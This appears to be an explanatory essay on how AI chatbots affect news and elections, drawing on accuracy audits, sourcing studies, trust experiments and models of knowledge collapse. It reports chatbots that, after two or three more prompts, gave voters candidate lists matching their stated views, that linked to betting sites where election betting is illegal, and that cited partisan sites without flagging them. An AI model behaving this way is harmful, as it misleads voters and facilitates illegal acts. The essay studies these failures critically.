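The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits of AI assistants' answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, were the most common and affected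 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

The assistants in that audit are now more than a year old. Tests from 2026 have mostly concentrated on the US midterm elections, and their results vary widely:

- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections.
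- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, rated 12% of answers to general questions in English as inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% as incomplete or unclear. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.
- Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a story by the US broadcaster NPR about a test of seven AI products in October. About 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

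Some of the variation may come from the length of the answers. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 14% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 15 claims has a 37% chance. A chatbot that explains a candidate's record at length will give more answers with errors than one that gives a polling date, even if it is equally accurate on each fact. The share of answers with an error is still the relevant figure for someone relying on a single answer about how to vote.

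Accuracy also depends heavily on the product. In the October test, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If the researchers asked each product the same number of questions, the average for the other four was about 7%. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers used its developer interface for part of the work. The nonprofit that commissioned the test said it had compared the answers from that interface with those from Claude's web version and found them similar.

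A chatbot's accuracy matters most in comparison with what people would otherwise have read. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few voters will spend hours researching candidates in a county clerk's office. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but chatbots have since become more accurate.

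NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) directly compared AI answers with ordinary search results. Reporters and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half assumed the story was true, such as one about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they failed to challenge a falsehood less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. But the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the results themselves, though Google's did much better than Microsoft Bing's. Google objected that such questions are rare.

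This test shows that people who deliberately ask a chatbot about a rumour may do better than people who search for it. Far more people read whatever summary appears, and they may do worse.

AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to a working paper by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher, cited by NPR. Wack and other researchers also found that training language models on fact-checking articles may greatly improve their answers. Chatbots could therefore become less accurate about a subject if local papers stop covering it, even if the technology doesn't change.

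### Can people judge what they read?

Americans had trouble separating fact from opinion before chatbots became popular. In 2018, Pew Research Center asked adults to classify five factual statements and five opinions. Only 26% identified all five factual statements, and 35% identified all five opinions, though both figures are well above the roughly 3% expected from guessing. People were also more likely to classify a statement as factual if it favoured their political side.

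Readers use clues to make these judgements, such as the name of the newspaper or the word "opinion" above a column. AI answers often leave them out. For *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four companies' models about 2,267 Canadian news stories without web search. Where the models knew something about the story, 92% of their answers gave no source. With web search, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the researchers asked for sources, the share rose to between 74% and 97%, so the companies could easily show readers more sources.

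Naming a source does not help readers much if they don't know who is behind it. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of 168 answers about the midterms. About 81 cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one of those answers identified such a site as partisan. The result is too lopsided to be explained by NewsGuard's commercial interest in the problem.

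Chatbots can also help people judge sources. When NPR's testers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it answered that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better. In a poll that Anchor Change describes, 43% of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check claims.

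To judge sources without such help, readers need some knowledge of their own. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model a person who hears from an expert who knows the truth and from a bluffer who knows nothing. Both want to be believed, and the listener has only a rough idea of the answer. Suppose the answer is a number that could be anywhere from 0 to 100, such as how many jobs a factory will cut, and the listener can rule out claims too far from her own estimate. On the model's assumptions, the results are:

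| How close the listener's own estimate is to the truth | Chance that she can rule out the bluffer | Chance that she picks the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 | 81% | 91% |
| Within 40 | 41% | 71% |

The two listeners hear the same sources, but the better-informed one learns the exact answer about twice as often. The gap between them does not always widen, because the less-informed listener has more to learn and her uncertainty falls more on average.

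In this model, the expert tells the truth even when competing with a bluffer for the same audience. Listeners who can't tell which speaker is right choose the one with the more extreme claim, so the bluffer gains nothing by sticking to safe, moderate claims. Speculation therefore doesn't have to drive out truthful reporting. But the expert in the model gets the facts for free, while a newspaper has to pay for reporting.

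### Worry about fakes and demand for a trusted newspaper

If people can't tell what is real, they might stop trusting news or rely more on sources they already trust. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) tested this with readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. The researchers randomly gave some readers a quiz on which pictures AI had made and others a quiz on where news photographs had been taken. Readers got 28% of the questions right on the AI quiz and 88% on the other.

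In a July 2026 version of the study, which had 17,199 participants, those who took the AI quiz became considerably more worried about misinformation (by 0.31 standard deviations) and slightly less trusting of every news source, including Süddeutsche Zeitung. Yet over the next three days they visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the other group. They visited political and economic news more often, but not sport.

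Subscriptions changed more. After five months, about 2.9% of the AI quiz group had cancelled, compared with about 4.1% of the other group. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping these readers would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. They explain the result with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable but affects a careful newspaper less than its rivals, so readers trust it less than before but still value it more than the alternatives.

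This is good evidence that trust and demand can move in opposite directions, and it gives publishers a reason to invest in accuracy. But 94% of the participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and they rated it 2.9 out of 3 for trust, compared with about 0.26 for TikTok. The experiment shows that worried readers return to a source they already trust, which in this case was a good one. Someone who most trusts a partisan YouTuber might return to that YouTuber instead.

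The worry about misinformation may not last. In a follow-up survey in February 2026, with a smaller and different sample, people who had taken the AI quiz were no more concerned than those who had not. Repeated exposure to fakes could have a different effect from a single quiz. Trust in news generally is falling. A University of Oxford survey found that it was 37% across 48 markets in 2026, the lowest since the survey began measuring it in 2015.

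### Do people still know the same things?

People who know few of the same facts find it harder to argue productively about a school budget or a court ruling. AI could leave people with fewer facts in common even while each of them learns more. Suppose ten facts matter to a local election. If two neighbours read the same newspaper and it reports four of them, both know the same four. If each instead asks a chatbot their own questions and learns six, and their questions overlap only by chance, they will have an average of 3.6 facts in common.

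Chatbots also use different sources. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five AI models searched for and cited when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races. Grok drew heavily on the New York Times and Claude on Wikipedia. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT project studying how answers differ between voters, but the researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

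Personal advice from chatbots could divide people further. NPR's reporters posed as liberal, conservative and independent voters in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first, but after two or three more prompts, all except Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates that matched their stated views. OpenAI objected that the reporters had tried to provoke this response. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice made up only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in a week in September.

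The MIT and Senate studies examine what chatbots produce, so they can't show whether two voters who use them end up knowing fewer of the same things. Liu and Zhu's model predicts that agreement will fall, but that prediction is also untested. Chatbots may instead give people more in common than they would otherwise have had, because a billion people would be using a few chatbots rather than thousands of different outlets.

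Relying on one shared source also has risks. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and then influence those beliefs. In the model, replacing several specialised systems with a single global one leaves people worse informed about at least one subject. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every case the model covers, which is an argument for local newspapers to run their own chatbots.

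### Learning less and adding less

The supply of new knowledge also depends on how much ordinary people learn for themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse separates general knowledge, such as how bonds and shares work, from knowledge of a person's own situation, such as how much risk an investor can bear. People need both to make good decisions. They usually learn the two together, and some of the general knowledge they pick up reaches others.

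AI that tells her what to buy replaces most of the reason to learn. She makes a better decision today, but contributes less to the general knowledge that other people and the AI itself draw on. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* gives a simplified version of how the shared stock of knowledge changes from one period to the next, which can be written as

*G*′ = (1 − δ)*G* + *pe*

where *G* is the stock now, δ is the share that is lost in each period, *e* is the effort people put into learning and *p* is how much of that effort reaches the stock. Suppose 10% is lost each year and AI permanently reduces effort by a quarter. The stock eventually falls by a quarter as well, but it is only 2.5% smaller after one year and about 10% smaller after five. A survey would have difficulty detecting the change in time.

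In the full model, general knowledge can fall much further, because it makes a person's own learning more useful. As it shrinks, people have even less reason to learn. If they readily give up learning and AI's personal advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the advice is never misleading. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could deliberately limit the precision of AI's personal advice. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in the model, and they seem much easier to defend politically.

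The evidence so far comes mostly from websites where people share knowledge for free. Besides the decline on Stack Overflow within six months of ChatGPT's release, Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. But *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that these discussions may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count them. People may also use the time AI saves to work on harder problems and share what they find.

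This mechanism threatens professional reporting less than it threatens Wikipedia. A court reporter attends hearings because her employer pays her to, whether or not she could get a summary from a chatbot. Her work is at risk mainly if her employer loses the revenue that pays her, which is a separate reason the public might get fewer facts. But she does depend on people who notice something wrong and understand enough to call her, and people who have stopped learning how their council works may not call.

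If reporters leave, other people will still supply chatbots with material. In *Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"*, Gorchinskaya expects them to be people who want to persuade or sell. She cites an estimate that one Russian-linked network publishes 3 million fake news articles a year, compared with about 2 million pieces from Reuters. Nobody knows how many people read the fake articles, but a chatbot that searches the web can find them.

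### What AI adds

AI can also make existing reporting useful to many more people. Fang argues that earlier technologies gave people access to information, while AI helps them understand it. For example, millions of people can open a town's budget online, but few can work out what it means for their street. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% of people who use chatbots for news said they do so partly to translate news into their preferred language, and 30% to make it easier to understand. Caulfield once used a chatbot to find and summarise the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

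Translation has a weakness, however, because a model's answers can depend on the language of the question. NPR describes a study in Nature in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern in other countries with little media freedom. A reader who asks in her own language may therefore get the version of events her government prefers, although an English-language report would have told her more.

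Fang also sees a chance for small newsrooms to offer new kinds of analysis. iTromsø, a newspaper in Arctic Norway with an editorial staff of 25, used statistical analysis of economic data to investigate whether Airbnb rentals raise local house prices. The investigation was original reporting as well as analysis, and iTromsø published the uncertainty along with the findings.

The third benefit optimists expect is balanced summaries, and people do seem to want them. Users of the experimental news app in Chopra's study chose "Facts Only" more than any other option, and 35% of people who get news from chatbots use them partly to combine stories from different outlets. It is less clear whether chatbots deliver balance. Forum AI judged that 90% of the answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so the figure is weak evidence about bias alone.

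These benefits will go to the people who need them least if chatbots continue to attract mainly keen news readers. They could matter much more in countries with few reliable outlets, including some where chatbot use is growing fastest.

### When does speculation do harm?

Scored forecasts and well-informed columns can both add to what readers know, so a larger share of speculation doesn't necessarily make people worse informed. The iTromsø study, for example, gave readers an estimate and its uncertainty, which was more useful than a list of rents.

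The harm is much clearer when speculation replaces reporting. If a newspaper replaces its council reporter with a columnist, the column may be sensible, but residents will not learn from it that the council has sold a park to a developer. Accuracy audits would miss this loss because they test the answers people get, not the facts nobody found. To measure it, researchers would have to count the local meetings reporters attended, the documents they obtained or the exclusive stories they published. Losing reporting can do harm even when opinion doesn't replace it. After Craigslist reduced American papers' political coverage, voters followed party lines more closely, although opinion columns had not obviously replaced the missing articles.

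Speculation also does harm when people take it for fact, and AI answers could make this mistake easier. In the October voting test, researchers asked chatbots about criticisms that candidates' opponents had made. The chatbots generally relied on less trustworthy sources for these answers than for other questions. A reader who would easily recognise an accusation on a partisan website may mistake a chatbot's calm summary of it for background information.

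Forecasts can pass for facts in the same way. All the products in that test commonly cited prediction markets when researchers asked who was winning a race. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, found that the leading chatbots also gave direct links for placing bets, although betting on elections is a crime in Texas. The odds gave voters a reasonable summary of what was known about a Senate race with many traders, but in a small race with few traders they may reflect little more than one supporter's bet.
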